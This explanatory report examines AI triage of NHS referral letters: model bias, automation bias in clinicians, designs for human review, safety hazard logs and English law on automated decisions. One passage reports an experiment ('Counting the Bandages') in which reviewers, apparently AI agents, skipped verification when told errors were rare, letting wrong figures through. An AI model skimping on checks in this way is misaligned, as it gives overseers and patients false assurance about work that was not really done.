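Language models that have never seen a hospital's records can also treat groups differently. In *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias*, Lee, Shang and colleagues (2026) made 12 versions of each real emergency patient's case, changing only sex and race. The models' urgency ratings differed by sex, and the gap was wider for some racial groups. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* describes a much larger test, in which Omar and colleagues gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases in 32 versions each. Models more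 often recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments for patients labelled as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+, and advanced scans for those labelled as rich. Bias can thus lead to unnecessary treatment as well as neglect, and a hospital that checked only for under-triage would miss the unnecessary treatment.

The way a case is written can also affect how accurately a model triages it. In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked doctors and five language models whether patients could look after themselves, needed to be seen in person, or needed a test or referral. They then rewrote some cases in a more emotional or more hesitant tone, and changed or removed the patient's gender in others. On the original cases, GPT-4o matched the agreed answer 91.7% of the time and individual doctors 90.5%. GPT-4o's accuracy fell by about 10 percentage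 points on the emotional versions.

A rewrite might have changed the medical facts by accident, so Gourabathina and colleagues repeated the analysis on only the cases where the doctors' majority answer had stayed the same. The doctors' accuracy rose by 0.8 points, while GPT-4o's fell by 3.6 and two other models' fell by 13 and 14. The models also recommended unnecessary care more often than the doctors did. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) likewise found that gender and writing style affected models more than people. All five models in the newer study are well behind today's best, which may be more consistent.

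A patient who struggles to describe symptoms in English may give the GP less to write down. The patient's accent or spelling does not reach the software directly, because the GP writes the referral letter, but a short, vague letter is hard for any reader to grade. A consultant may notice the missing detail and ask for more, while software can do so only if its designers have given it that option.

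Patients also differ in how able they are to catch mistakes themselves. HSSIB found that some delayed replies came to light only because patients had chased them. Patients who speak little English, or who are too ill or too unsure of the system to keep phoning, are less likely to chase, so mistakes with their letters will probably stay hidden longest.

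## What does a clinician's reading add, and does a human check work?

Triage software answers the questions its designers chose, usually which department the patient needs and how soon. A clinician can also notice details outside those questions, such as looser stools mentioned at the end of a letter about swollen knuckles. This is a reason to keep a person in the process only if clinicians do notice such details, including when the program's answer is already on their screen.

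### What a reader can notice

Suppose a GP refers a 70-year-old man for knee pain and attaches blood results showing severe anaemia, which the letter doesn't mention. Anaemia at that age can be a sign of bowel cancer, and perhaps nobody has acted on the result. Another letter lists 10mg a day of methotrexate, a common arthritis drug that patients should take once a week. A daily dose can kill them. A third letter, about a toddler's sore wrist, mentions two other injuries this year, which raises a safeguarding concern because someone may be hurting or neglecting the child.

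Letters can also contradict themselves, as when the GP has ticked "routine" but describes a sudden loss of vision. GPs sometimes hint at a worry they can't justify by writing that a patient "never normally complains" or "just isn't right". In *Perceptions and insights*, a study of AI-assisted psychiatric triage, one participant found the system acceptable but thought it could miss a "gut" feeling.

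A hospital could use a language model to look for most of these things, but somebody still has to act on what it finds, and a clinician can phone the sender. *Impact of a referral management "gateway" on the quality of referral letters* describes a centre for 47 English practices where a GP triaged most planned referrals. If a letter lacked information, that GP phoned the sender within three to five days of its arrival.

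No reader can learn from a referral letter what the sender left out. In *The quality of communication about older patients*, a panel graded 100 referral letters about older patients arriving at hospital. It rated the description of medicines as poor in 44 letters and that of the patient's social network as poor in 92. The letters would often not have revealed a dangerous dose or a neglectful home. However, only 19 came from the patient's usual GP, so letters for planned referrals may be better.

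There seems to be no study of how often clinicians catch such problems while triaging referral letters. If clinicians stopped reading the letters, a hospital might miss one such problem in every 50 letters or one in every 5,000.

It is also unclear how closely clinicians read referrals. For *The consultants' role in the referring process with general practitioners*, Thorsen, Hartveit and Baerheim (2013) interviewed 13 Norwegian hospital consultants, who spent 30 seconds to ten minutes on each referral and handled up to 150 a week. A consultant who spends 30 seconds on a letter is unlikely to open the attachments. In some places the first reader isn't a clinician. *Co-design of clinician-facing report and implementation pathway for a digital questionnaire* reports that office or support staff typically triaged head and neck cancer referrals at the clinics its researchers visited, sometimes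 with a risk calculator.

### The case for stopping routine review

Two rheumatologists grading the same letter agree about two-thirds of the time, and earlier studies that Roberts cites found that training made little difference to agreement. Whether a patient waits one month or three can depend on which clinician was on the rota that day, whereas a well-tested program at least applies the same policy to everyone.

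Reading referral letters also takes specialists away from patients. Roberts calls triage an administrative task because it treats nobody. Lim Fung and colleagues report that the arthritis software at the Royal Berkshire might have saved about eight hours of referral assessment a week. A rheumatologist could see 16 new patients in that time, at half an hour each. Some patients also get worse while their letters wait to be read.

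Some triage decisions also follow written guidelines closely enough that a specialist adds little. Andrea Jester, the surgeon who leads the hand service at Birmingham Women's and Children's, makes this argument in Health Tech World's *How automated triage changes the game for clinicians dealing with trauma referrals* (2024). "I'm too expensive a resource to sit at a computer," she says. Trainees in her department used to take up to 80 phone calls in a 24-hour shift, and she judged that software could have handled at least two-thirds of the referrals. Senior specialists wrote the care pathways for TriVice, a system that she estimates now triages three-quarters of the information arriving from outside the department. TriVice directs 36% of cases to local care.

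The article is promotional and gives no error rate. TriVice's task is also easier than reading GP letters, because it replaced phone calls about injuries and the referring clinician now enters the facts with a few clicks. A guideline can only give the right answer if the facts entered are right, and those facts may be hard to find in a GP's letter. A specialist's judgement matters most for patients who don't fit the guideline.

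### The case for keeping it

The most serious worry is that a classifier will miss rare, dangerous illnesses. It may have been trained on only a handful of letters about giant cell arteritis, whereas a rheumatologist knows to suspect the disease when a patient has a new headache and pain on chewing. The GP's urgency label does not reliably identify such patients either. In older audits of British breast and bowel clinics, many people who turned out to have cancer had been referred in letters that the GP had not marked as urgent.

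Human readers miss rare cases too, and a hospital can write a rule that sends every letter mentioning those two symptoms to a person. Such a rule is a good safeguard against dangers somebody has anticipated, but it does nothing for an illness nobody put on the list. A curious reader has a real advantage over a fixed rule in those cases, though perhaps a smaller one over a language model with broad medical knowledge.

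If nobody reads the routine letters, nobody can report a pattern of mistakes in them, and the hospital loses a way of finding out that the software is wrong. Supporters of automation can rightly reply that checking a random sample would find common mistakes at a fraction of the cost, but a mistake that affects ten patients a year could take a long time to appear in a small sample.

Clinicians who stop reading referral letters may get worse at it. Trainees would have fewer chances to learn to recognise when a vague letter describes a serious illness, and if the software broke down, people out of practice would have to deal with the backlog. This is plausible, but no one seems to have studied it in clinicians who triage referrals, and they would still use most of the same judgement in clinic.

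When a GP rings to say that a patient is deteriorating, it helps if somebody at the hospital has read the referral letter. Under full automation, the first hospital clinician to know anything about the patient may be the one who meets them months later. However, a consultant who spent 30 seconds on a letter in March will hardly remember it in June, and software could show a summary to whoever answers the phone. This argument holds for patients who have an appointment, but it is much weaker for those whose referral the software has returned or answered with advice, because a specialist may never look at their case.

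Patients seem to want both a clinician and a good system. In the survey reported in *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, people were 18 percentage points more likely to choose an imagined medical visit if a clinician was involved. They were 25 points more likely to choose it if the AI performed as well as a specialist, and 33 points more likely if it performed better. The survey was about visits, and people may care less about who reads a referral letter.

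### What doctors do with wrong advice

Human review protects patients only if the reviewer catches the software's mistakes. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's suggestion without checking it properly, can prevent this. Recent experiments have measured it in doctors diagnosing illnesses or reading images. These tasks differ from triaging letters but involve the same kind of check.

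*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's suggestions. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six suggestions. Those doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, while the others scored 84.9%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points.

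If the whole loss came from the three flawed cases, it was about 28 points on each. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of the doctors consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the wrong advice was probably larger. The trial had no group without AI, so it cannot show whether the doctors would have done better on their own.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 doctors each answered 16 questions about skin disease. They answered each question alone, then saw an AI system's answer with its sources and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Of the 736 answers, 110 went from wrong to right and 23 from right to wrong.

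The doctor was right and the AI was wrong in 48 cases, which are the ones that matter for a human check on triage. The doctors kept their own answer in 31 of them. When they thought that none of the AI's sources supported its answer, they kept their own in 23 of 25 cases. When a source seemed to support it, they did so in only 8 of 23. A triage program that quotes a sentence from the letter to justify "routine" might influence a reviewer in the same way.

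The study also suggests that a human check does not always add safety, because a reviewer can overrule good decisions as well as bad ones. The counts imply that the AI's own answers were right in 87.5% of the 736 decisions, so the doctors would have scored about five points higher by copying it every time. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes two randomised trials, by Goh and colleagues and by Everett and colleagues, in which doctors working with AI likewise did not clearly beat the AI alone. But a test question usually contains all the facts and has one right answer, so these studies gave the doctors little chance to add what a reader of referral letters might, such as spotting a second illness.

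Time pressure can make wrong AI advice more harmful. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimate in view. The experts replaced a correct estimate with a wrong one from the AI at a rate of about 7%, in line with the 6% to 11% found in earlier research. A time limit on half of the images did not make this more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger because the experts relied more on the AI's estimate.

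Two other experiments showed larger effects. *From model failure to system harm* describes a randomised study of 457 clinicians in which systematically biased AI lowered diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. Showing the clinicians an image-based explanation of the AI's reasoning did not significantly protect them. *Augmentation or erosion* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, who told 27 radiologists that an AI had graded a set of mammograms. The first ten grades were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced readers were right on 82.3% of mammograms when the grade was correct, but on 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced readers, the figure fell from 79.7% to 19.8%.

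### What reduces the bias

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial of 72 doctors, again with six cases and errors in three of the AI's suggestions. Half of the doctors also saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on standard tests, and a traffic light and score that three other language models had given each suggestion. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the doctors who saw the suggestions alone, although the true benefit could be anywhere from 1.4 to 13.9 points. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports an experiment with 175 university students acting as clinicians, in which a warning about errors also made participants less likely to adopt the AI's bias.

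*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* found no sign that specialists copied the chatbot's assessments in real consultations. It compared their notes on patients who had used the chatbot beforehand with notes on patients who hadn't, and a program trained to tell the two sets apart did little better than chance. This is reassuring about doctors who have the patient in front of them, but it is weaker evidence about how they handle a wrong assessment. If the chatbot was usually right, the notes would look alike whether or not the doctors had relied on it.

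Expert review can also catch mistakes. In *Mobile AI-Assisted Oral Lesion Triage for Community Oral Cancer Screening*, reviewers found four high-risk mouth lesions that the AI had missed. The reviewers knew what the AI had decided, so they may have overlooked others. They also had a formal process for settling disagreements, which few people working through a long queue of letters will have.

### Why a quick check misses rare errors

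The experiments planted far more errors than a decent triage program should make, which probably made the reviewers more alert than they would be at work. In the invented hospital with 100,000 letters a year, the software marks 87,450 letters as routine, including 150 for patients who are urgent, so about one in 583 is a mistake. A consultant who checks 150 of the routine letters a week will meet a mistake roughly once a month. A consultant who spots half of these mistakes will find one about every two months, and will never hear about most of the others.

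The reviewer learns from that experience that the software is nearly always right and concludes, perhaps wrongly, that checking is a waste of time. A related problem, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect, is that people miss rare targets more often than common ones, even when both are equally visible. They get used to answering "nothing here" and stop looking sooner.

In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), reviewers checked less when they expected fewer errors. An error appeared in 30% of the drafts. When the reviewers knew this, they looked something up in all 40 reviews. When they were told the rate was 3%, they looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews, and a wrong figure got through in 22.5% of the documents, compared with none when they knew the true rate. Skipping the checks saved 21 minutes per draft but led to an average of 135 minutes of later repairs. The reviewers appear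 to have been AI agents, so the experiment is only suggestive about people. It also did not test the low-prevalence effect.

Proper checking is slow. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026), three doctors reviewed 24 AI-drafted reports. They judged the drafts almost as good as their own work but reported no real time savings, because they still had to verify everything. If clinicians at a trust review the software's decisions in a tenth of the time that triage used to take, they are probably not reading the letters.

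At one minute a letter, checking all 87,450 routine decisions would take about 1,460 hours a year. If reviewers caught half of the 150 misses, they would spend more than 19 hours of clinician time for each patient found, enough to see about 39 new patients in clinic. Reading each letter carefully for five minutes might catch 83% of the misses, the share of urgent patients that the Canadian rheumatologist graded correctly, but would take about 58 hours per patient found. Some of those patients would have cancer or be losing their sight, so the time may be justified, but even 19 hours per patient is a lot for a check that misses half of the mistakes.

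*From model failure to system harm* cites recent work on what makes oversight meaningful. The reviewer needs the knowledge to judge the decision, enough mental space to think about it, the authority to change it and a real opportunity to step in. A consultant triaging at the end of a clinic has the knowledge and the authority, but usually lacks the mental space and the opportunity to step in.

### Choosing which letters a person reads

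Hospitals can divide the reading in several ways. The table applies the main ones to the same 100,000 letters.

| Arrangement | Letters clinicians read in a year | What gets past the check |
|---|---|---|
| Every letter, before the software acts | 100,000 | Patients whom the clinician misjudges |
| Every letter, after the software acts | 100,000 | Mistakes that look reasonable next to the software's answer |
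| Low-confidence letters only | 30,000, if the software passes on 30% | Confident mistakes |
| Every downgrade or return | Depends on how often the software goes against the GP | Patients whose GP also asked for a routine appointment |
| A random 2% of letters marked routine | About 1,750 | Nearly every individual mistake |
| None | 0 | Every mistake, until someone notices the harm |

If a clinician reads every letter before the software acts, the patient gets a fresh opinion, which is free of automation bias if the software's answer stays hidden until the clinician has recorded a decision. The software then saves only office work. Letting the software act first gets patients into the queue faster, but the reviewer starts from its answer, and the hospital has to undo any mistakes. A correction within a week does no harm to a patient in a queue of several months, but a patient who has already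 had a letter saying that no appointment is needed may have stopped seeking help before the correction arrives.

If clinicians read only the letters below a confidence threshold, they spend their time on the hard cases and have a reason to read carefully, since they know that each letter is doubtful. However, they miss the letters that the software gets wrong with a high score. The traffic light in the trial of 72 doctors suggests a partial remedy, sending a letter to a person whenever two different models give different results. Some errors would still get through, because models make many of the same mistakes.

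If clinicians have little time to read letters, the best rule is probably that they read every letter the software downgrades or returns. In these cases the software is overriding someone who has examined the patient, and the possible harm is large. The rule also catches many letters from GPs who were worried but couldn't say why, provided they asked for an urgent appointment. It doesn't help a patient with an unrecognised cancer whose GP thought the problem was minor. A hospital could widen the rule to cover any letter that mentions a listed danger sign, a child at risk or an abnormal result, whatever urgency the GP chose.

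Sampling estimates how often the software fails, but it protects very few patients directly. A 2% sample of the routine letters would contain only about three of the 150 missed patients. At five minutes a letter, which gives clinicians time to read properly, it would take about 146 hours a year, a tenth of the time needed to glance at every routine letter for one minute. Sampling works well alongside mandatory review of downgrades because it measures the errors that the review cannot catch.

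If no clinician reads the referral letter, the hospital relies on patients and GPs to complain about a triage mistake, and on the clinic to notice it when the patient finally arrives.

### Software that checks people

Clinicians can also triage first, as usual, with software then used to check for their mistakes. *Supporting the classification of patients in public hospitals in Chile* (Dunstan, Villena and colleagues, 2021) describes this approach at the Chilean hospital that found 87 misclassified referrals. Chilean law guarantees a maximum wait for 85 health problems. Someone at each hospital, typically a nurse, reads the GP's reason for referral and decides whether the guarantee covers it. If the nurse wrongly decides that it doesn't, the patient joins a much slower queue. A study of nearly a million patients found an association between waiting time in that queue and death. In 2018 the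 health authorities estimated that about 10% of patients with guaranteed conditions were not getting priority.

Deciding whether a referral qualifies for a guarantee can be fiddly. One guarantee covers gallbladder surgery to prevent cancer between the ages of 35 and 49, so a 36-year-old with gallstones qualifies, but the GP may not use the condition's official name. Experts still mostly agree when the criteria are fixed. Three experts gave the same answer for 829 of 941 referrals, with a kappa of 0.80, well above the figures for judging urgency.

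The software checks only the patients whom staff have not already put in the fast queue. It uses the patient's age and the reason for referral, which averages about five words. When its assessment differs from the nurse's, it shows the case to a member of staff, who accepts or rejects the suggestion. Staff used the software voluntarily.

This program would have been dangerous as the sole reader. It found only 55% of the expert-labelled referrals that the guarantee covered, so it would have put almost half of the entitled patients in the slow queue. It was useful as a second reader because the patients it missed were no worse off than before. If it also found only 55% of the nurses' mistakes, then besides the 87 patients whose referrals it corrected, about 70 others would have stayed in the wrong queue.

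An NHS hospital could do the same with letters that clinicians have marked routine. In the invented hospital, clinicians working alone would miss about 510 urgent patients a year. Software with 95% sensitivity would miss only about 26 of these if its mistakes were unrelated to the clinicians' mistakes. The real number missed would be higher, because clinicians and software both struggle with poor letters. The software would also flag up to 9,700 letters that clinicians had correctly marked routine, and if nearly all of its alerts are false, clinicians may start dismissing them unread.

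St Bartholomew's Hospital in London has used software to look for forgotten follow-up actions. According to Barts Health's *AI used to spot missing appointments* (2024), the tool read letters from outpatient clinics for people born with heart defects. It searched for phrases that called for a follow-up appointment, a scan or a referral to another specialist, then checked the patient's electronic record to see whether the action had been taken. In six months it read 1,500 letters and found 16 high-risk cases, about one in 94, that needed action to prevent a delay or even serious harm. The hospital also used it for urological cancers.

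The hospital's own clinics had written these letters, so the tool did no triage. Barts Health does not say how many false alarms staff had to investigate or how many cases the tool missed. But a similar check on incoming referrals could find anaemia that nobody followed up, or a patient whose referral a clerk had cancelled by accident. Neither the Chilean nor the London system reduces how much clinicians have to read, and staff who know that a program will check their work may read less carefully.

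## May a hospital let software decide without a clinician?

Under the rules in force in England in December 2026, a hospital may let software decide without a clinician only in narrow cases. The software may accept a referral by applying fixed criteria that clinicians have approved. The hospital may not use the unattended route into the NHS e-Referral Service (e-RS) for anything that involves clinical judgement. Data protection law also restricts fully automated decisions based on health information, possibly including some that the e-RS conditions allow.

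### The conditions for unattended triage in e-RS

NHS Digital's automation guidance requires a clinician to review most referrals. It makes an exception for assessments that follow guidelines so closely that no clinician needs to intervene. A hospital that wants software to record the outcomes of these assessments with nobody logged in must submit its plan to a panel at NHS England, which may take up to 20 working days to review it.

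The workflow must not include clinical decision-making. Clinicians must approve the referral criteria. The hospital must draw a diagram of each workflow, assess its risks and check with any outside organisation whose systems are connected for knock-on effects. It must also keep an audit log, monitor the process continuously and have a procedure for failures.

The hospital's chief information officer and its Caldicott Guardian, the senior person who protects the confidentiality of patients' information, must both agree to the plan. The hospital must also name a senior person responsible for all the automated actions. NHS Digital's connection terms don't require this person to be a clinician.

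The conditions set no minimum accuracy and don't require a parallel run, so a poorly chosen rule could meet all of them if the clinicians who approved it overlooked something.

The conditions for unattended write-back don't apply if a program suggests an outcome that a logged-in member of staff then submits, or if it records its decision in the hospital's own patient administration system, as RITA did in Edinburgh. Safety standards, medical device law and data protection law might still apply to either design.

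The single point of access is a further obstacle, because a hospital that let software decide alone in the first ten specialties would depart from NHS England's guidance on clinical review, whichever computer system it used. But the guidance is not law, and NHS England told HSSIB that it planned further changes to the wording on who should respond.

### Where fixed criteria end and clinical decisions begin

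Neither NHS Digital document defines clinical decision-making. The connection terms require "an automated administrative action" that needs no clinical intervention by a user. The guidance gives only one example, a service that accepts patients by age, sex, area and a few health indicators. A practical test, though not NHS Digital's, is whether a clerk with no medical training could apply the approved criteria and always get the same answer. If the clerk would sometimes have to ask a clinician, the software is probably making a clinical decision at that point.

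Suppose a clinic accepts anyone aged 40 to 70 whose latest blood pressure is at least 160/100. A clerk could apply this rule, because the clinicians used their judgement when they chose the numbers. Software should be allowed to apply it without a clinician if the age and blood pressure are in structured fields.

NHS Digital's example covers only accepting referrals, though. If the hospital also used the rule to return everyone who failed it, the software would send back a 39-year-old with a blood pressure of 210/130, who may need help the same day. Patients who fail the rule should go to a clinician.

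A hospital almost certainly may not let a trained urgency classifier decide without a clinician. Clinicians can't meaningfully approve its criteria, because the program learns from training how much weight to give each word. The Dutch rheumatology classifier, for example, treated "collegial regards" as a sign of fibromyalgia, which the clinicians who tested it are very unlikely to have approved.

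If clinicians approved a rule such as "treat a letter as routine if the program is at least 95% confident", they would be approving the program's test results, and the program would still be weighing symptoms to decide how soon a patient needs care. A supplier might argue that the score is itself the criterion, but the program would still produce that score by weighing symptoms. NHS England's general guide to automation similarly distinguishes AI from robotic process automation by describing AI as the simulation of mental processes that include decision-making.

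A language model is a harder case because clinicians can read and approve its prompt. But written criteria are not fixed if they need interpretation. A clerk could not say whether a woman who "struggles with buttons" has "severe functional impairment", so a model that decides this is making a clinical decision.

A hospital might get approval for a narrower system, in which the model copies a blood pressure reading from the letter and a fixed rule makes the decision. This would still go wrong if the letter gave three readings and the model had to choose between them. The hospital could have the software pass every such letter to a clinician, but it is uncertain whether the panel would accept this. NHS Digital advises hospitals to contact its team early in the design.

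### The two safety standards

DCB0129 applies to the manufacturers of health software and DCB0160 to the organisations that use it. Each organisation needs a suitably qualified clinical safety officer and a file containing three main documents. The risk management plan sets out how the organisation will manage clinical risk. The hazard log lists what could go wrong, with the causes and the controls. The clinical safety case presents the evidence that the system is safe for a given use and setting at a given point in its life.

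The manufacturer has to share its safety case and hazard log, but the hospital must still assess its own way of working. If the manufacturer has shown only that its product is safe when a consultant checks every answer, its safety case would not cover a hospital that removes that check.

Health bodies must currently "have regard to" the standards, according to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*, although official documents often call them mandatory. In general, this means that a hospital must take them into account and needs a good reason to depart from them. Parliament has since created powers that allow a standard to impose a duty to comply. These took effect in July 2025 for health and care organisations and in February 2026 for suppliers, but NHS England expects to use them for future revisions of the current versions, which date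 from 2018.

NHS England has started to revise the digital clinical safety standards. At its 2025 focus groups, participants identified AI governance as a gap, asked for stronger monitoring after a system goes live and wanted clearer consequences for organisations that don't comply. According to NHS England's *Review of digital clinical safety standards*, a public consultation ran from 29 June to 11 September 2026. NHS England does not appear to have published its response yet.

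Even for e-RS, none of the providers that HSSIB engaged with in 2026 could show that they had met DCB0160. Hospital safety officers said that e-RS was a "legacy" system, installed before the standard existed, and that they had prioritised newer software because they were short of staff and money. In general practice, people disagreed about whether the practice, a network of practices or the regional health board was responsible for compliance.

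NHS England, which supplies e-RS, had a safety file for the system. The file listed hazards such as delayed care and wrongly processed referrals, and providers could request it.

HSSIB did not survey every provider, and missing paperwork does not prove that e-RS is unsafe. But a hospital must carry out a DCB0160 assessment before using unattended write-back. If it assesses only the new program, it may miss hazards in the underlying system, such as referrals that drop off the worklist after 180 days.

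### A hazard log entry for an under-triaged letter

NHS England's *Clinical Safety*, a set of requirements for suppliers, asks for a log that follows each hazard from detection through risk evaluation and mitigation to monitoring. At the invented hospital with 100,000 letters a year, the software marks 150 urgent letters as routine each year. Suppose the software could not read an attachment in 30 of these cases, overrode a GP's request for an urgent appointment in 60, and matched the GP's request for a routine one in the other 60.

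| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The software marks an urgent letter as routine |
| Example | A patient with new rheumatoid arthritis joins the twelve-month queue |
| Causes | Unread blood results; a missed "no" or "not"; an illness that was rare in the training letters |
| Possible harm | Permanent joint damage; with other illnesses, loss of sight or death |
| Existing controls | The GP can resubmit the referral; the hospital contacts waiting patients every 12 weeks |
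| Initial clinical risk | Severe harm is possible; about 150 letters a year |
| New controls | A clinician reads every letter with an unreadable attachment, every letter that the software would downgrade, and a random 2% of the rest |
| Remaining risk | Severe harm is still possible; about 74 letters a year |
| Evidence | Results of the parallel run; a test that the program fetches every attachment |
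| Owner and review | A named clinical lead; review after any incident or any change to the model, the prompt or e-RS |

If clinicians catch 83% of the urgent letters they read, as the rheumatologist in the Canadian audit did, they would catch about 25 of the 30 letters with unreadable attachments and 50 of the 60 downgrades. The random sample would find about one more, leaving 74 urgent letters missed. Most of these patients' GPs also thought the case was routine, so catching these letters would require a further control, such as a list of danger signs.

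Neither existing control is strong, because the same program may give a resubmitted letter the same answer. The log should therefore record how much each control reduces the risk, with evidence.

Hospitals also fill in the form differently. *Review of the DCB 0129 and 0160 standards*, by Safehand, a consultancy that trains safety officers, reports that people interpret "Initial Clinical Risk" and "Existing Controls" in many ways. A hospital planning to remove human review might count the clinician's reading as an existing control when it scores the initial risk. The software would then look much safer than it will be once clinicians stop reading the referral letters.

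The safety officer then has to judge whether 74 missed patients a year is acceptable. Clinicians alone would miss about 510, but the hospital would need its own figures for both. It would also need a separate entry for the risk of repeated errors.

### When triage software is a medical device

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates medical devices under the Medical Devices Regulations 2002. Software is a device if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing, monitoring or treating disease. Whether software is a device therefore depends on how the manufacturer describes it as well as on what it does.

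A robot that only registers referrals has no medical purpose, and a program that summarises letters for a consultant may not have one either. HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* reports recent MHRA guidance that some software that listens to consultations is not a medical device if it is intended solely to transcribe, summarise, draft letters or suggest codes for a clinician to review. A supplier of referral summaries could argue the same for its product, but only while a clinician reviews the output.

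Software that uses a patient's symptoms to decide how soon they need care is much more likely to be a medical device. If a hospital ran it without human review, the supplier would be telling the MHRA that the product has a medical purpose while the hospital assured NHS England that its workflow contained no clinical decision-making. Because the legal tests differ, both statements could be true of a very simple rule, but they could hardly both be true of an urgency classifier.

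Many such products can go on the market in Class I, the lowest risk class in Great Britain. The manufacturer declares that the product meets the requirements and registers it with the MHRA, with no independent assessment beforehand. Software with a more direct role in diagnosis can fall into a higher class, which requires an independent assessment. A hospital buying a Class I triage tool therefore can't treat its registration as evidence that anyone outside the company has checked its accuracy.

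A trust could build its own tool instead of buying one, perhaps with the language models planned for the Federated Data Platform. MHRA's *Software and artificial intelligence (AI) as a medical device* refers such trusts to separate guidance on devices made in-house.

### What the MHRA has changed

New rules on monitoring medical devices after sale took effect in June 2025. The MHRA (2025) says they help it identify and act on safety and performance problems quickly. It also plans to make it easier for some products, including software, to reach the British market if American, Canadian or Australian regulators have approved them.

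In May 2026 the MHRA (2026) published draft regulations that would make larger changes, including requiring manufacturers' claims to match the device's stated purpose. That could stop a company from registering a product as an office tool and then advertising it to hospitals as a way to find urgent patients. The draft does not appear to have become law yet.

It is unclear whether the new regulations would put triage software in a higher class. In *Update to the medical devices regulatory regime* (2026), the law firm Hill Dickinson expects that the new classification rules may move some products to a different class. But the charity Patient Safety Learning (2026) summarises a Health Service Journal report that regulatory leaders feared the draft would still let a company certify its own AI chatbot for severe mental illness, in the same class as a walking stick.

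A national commission on AI in healthcare published its recommendations on 10 September 2026. HTN reports that the commission found many AI products are in Class I solely on the manufacturer's own assessment, which leaves their risks and benefits to patients poorly understood. The commission thinks some of these products may need more oversight before hospitals use them. It also wants a clearer definition of a medical device. *Safe, Fast and Trusted*, from the technology trade body techUK, adds that the definition should make clear when administrative tools and some low-risk decision aids are not devices.

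The government accepted all 44 recommendations on 6 October, according to *AI In Healthcare* (2026) by the law firm Gowling WLG. This did not immediately change the law, according to *UK Regulation Of AI In Healthcare Will Move To Lifecycle Monitoring* (2026) by Burges Salmon, another law firm. For now, a hospital choosing a triage product still has to work with the 2002 regulations, under which many products fall into the lowest risk class.

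### Automated decisions about health data

Data protection law applies to the decision about the patient, whether or not the software is a medical device. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 rewrote the relevant part of the UK GDPR, the country's main data protection law, with effect from 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes a move from a general ban with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system with safeguards. Most of that relaxation does not help hospitals, because Parliament kept strict limits for sensitive data, including health data.

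According to Wiggin's *Automated decision making*, these rules apply only if a system makes a decision about a person, the decision is significant, and no human is meaningfully involved.

Triage is a decision about a person, and it counts as significant if it has a legal effect or a "similarly significant" one. Choosing between two equally quick physiotherapy clinics probably does not qualify, but returning a referral or putting someone in a twelve-month queue probably does, because it can determine whether and when the patient gets treatment.

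The law is less clear on automatic acceptance. The hospital could argue that acceptance only gives patients what their GP asked for, although the definition in the UK GDPR is not limited to harmful effects. The parallel rule for law enforcement, under *Automated individual decision-making* (2018), refers to an "adverse legal effect", but the version that applies to hospitals omits "adverse".

### What counts as meaningful human involvement

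The test in the UK GDPR's section on *Automated individual decision-making* is whether a person is meaningfully involved "in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying it has to consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling, which includes using a person's data to predict their health, as an urgency classifier does.

LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report for public bodies in London, advises that human review must be timely, competent and "more than a token gesture". A consultant meets that standard if they read the letter and can choose a different outcome. Approving 50 outcomes with a single click probably isn't enough, even though the hospital could say a doctor had signed off every decision.

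Clinicians who approve a rule in advance take no part when software applies it to a patient. A hospital could therefore meet every NHS Digital condition for its blood pressure rule and still be making a solely automated decision. If automatic acceptance counts as significant, the hospital would also need one of the legal grounds for using health data in solely automated decisions.

Partial review also leaves some decisions without a clinician. If clinicians check a random 2% of the letters marked routine, nobody takes part in the other 98% of those decisions. If they read only the letters that the software downgrades, nobody takes part in the decisions on the rest. A clinician who reads every letter soon after the software has acted may well be meaningfully involved, provided they can still change the outcome before it affects the patient. This is less certain, because the software has already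 made the first decision.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, published draft guidance on the new rules in March 2026. Its *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) describes the guidance as a consultation version, and the final text does not appear to be out. ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) cites evidence that organisations apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently. Ministers may also define "meaningful human involvement" in further regulations, and Kennedys' *The UK DUA Act's Reform Pillars* advises organisations to watch for these.

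### The two legal grounds, and the patient's rights

If a significant decision uses health data and no human is meaningfully involved, the hospital needs one of the two grounds in Article 22B of the UK GDPR.

One ground for letting software decide without a clinician is the patient's explicit consent to the processing of all the personal data on which the decision relies. A GP could ask for consent when making the referral. But patients must be free to refuse, so the hospital would need clinicians to read the letters of those who refused, without making them wait longer as a result. Patients who want to be seen quickly may also feel they have little choice but to consent.

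The other ground has two parts. The decision must be necessary for a contract with the patient or be required or authorised by law, and the processing must also be necessary for reasons of substantial public interest. The provision NHS hospitals normally rely on to use health data, which covers providing care, is not enough here. A trust would have to identify a law that authorises the decision, and it is uncertain whether its general powers to run health services would be sufficient. A trust planning this should get specific legal advice.

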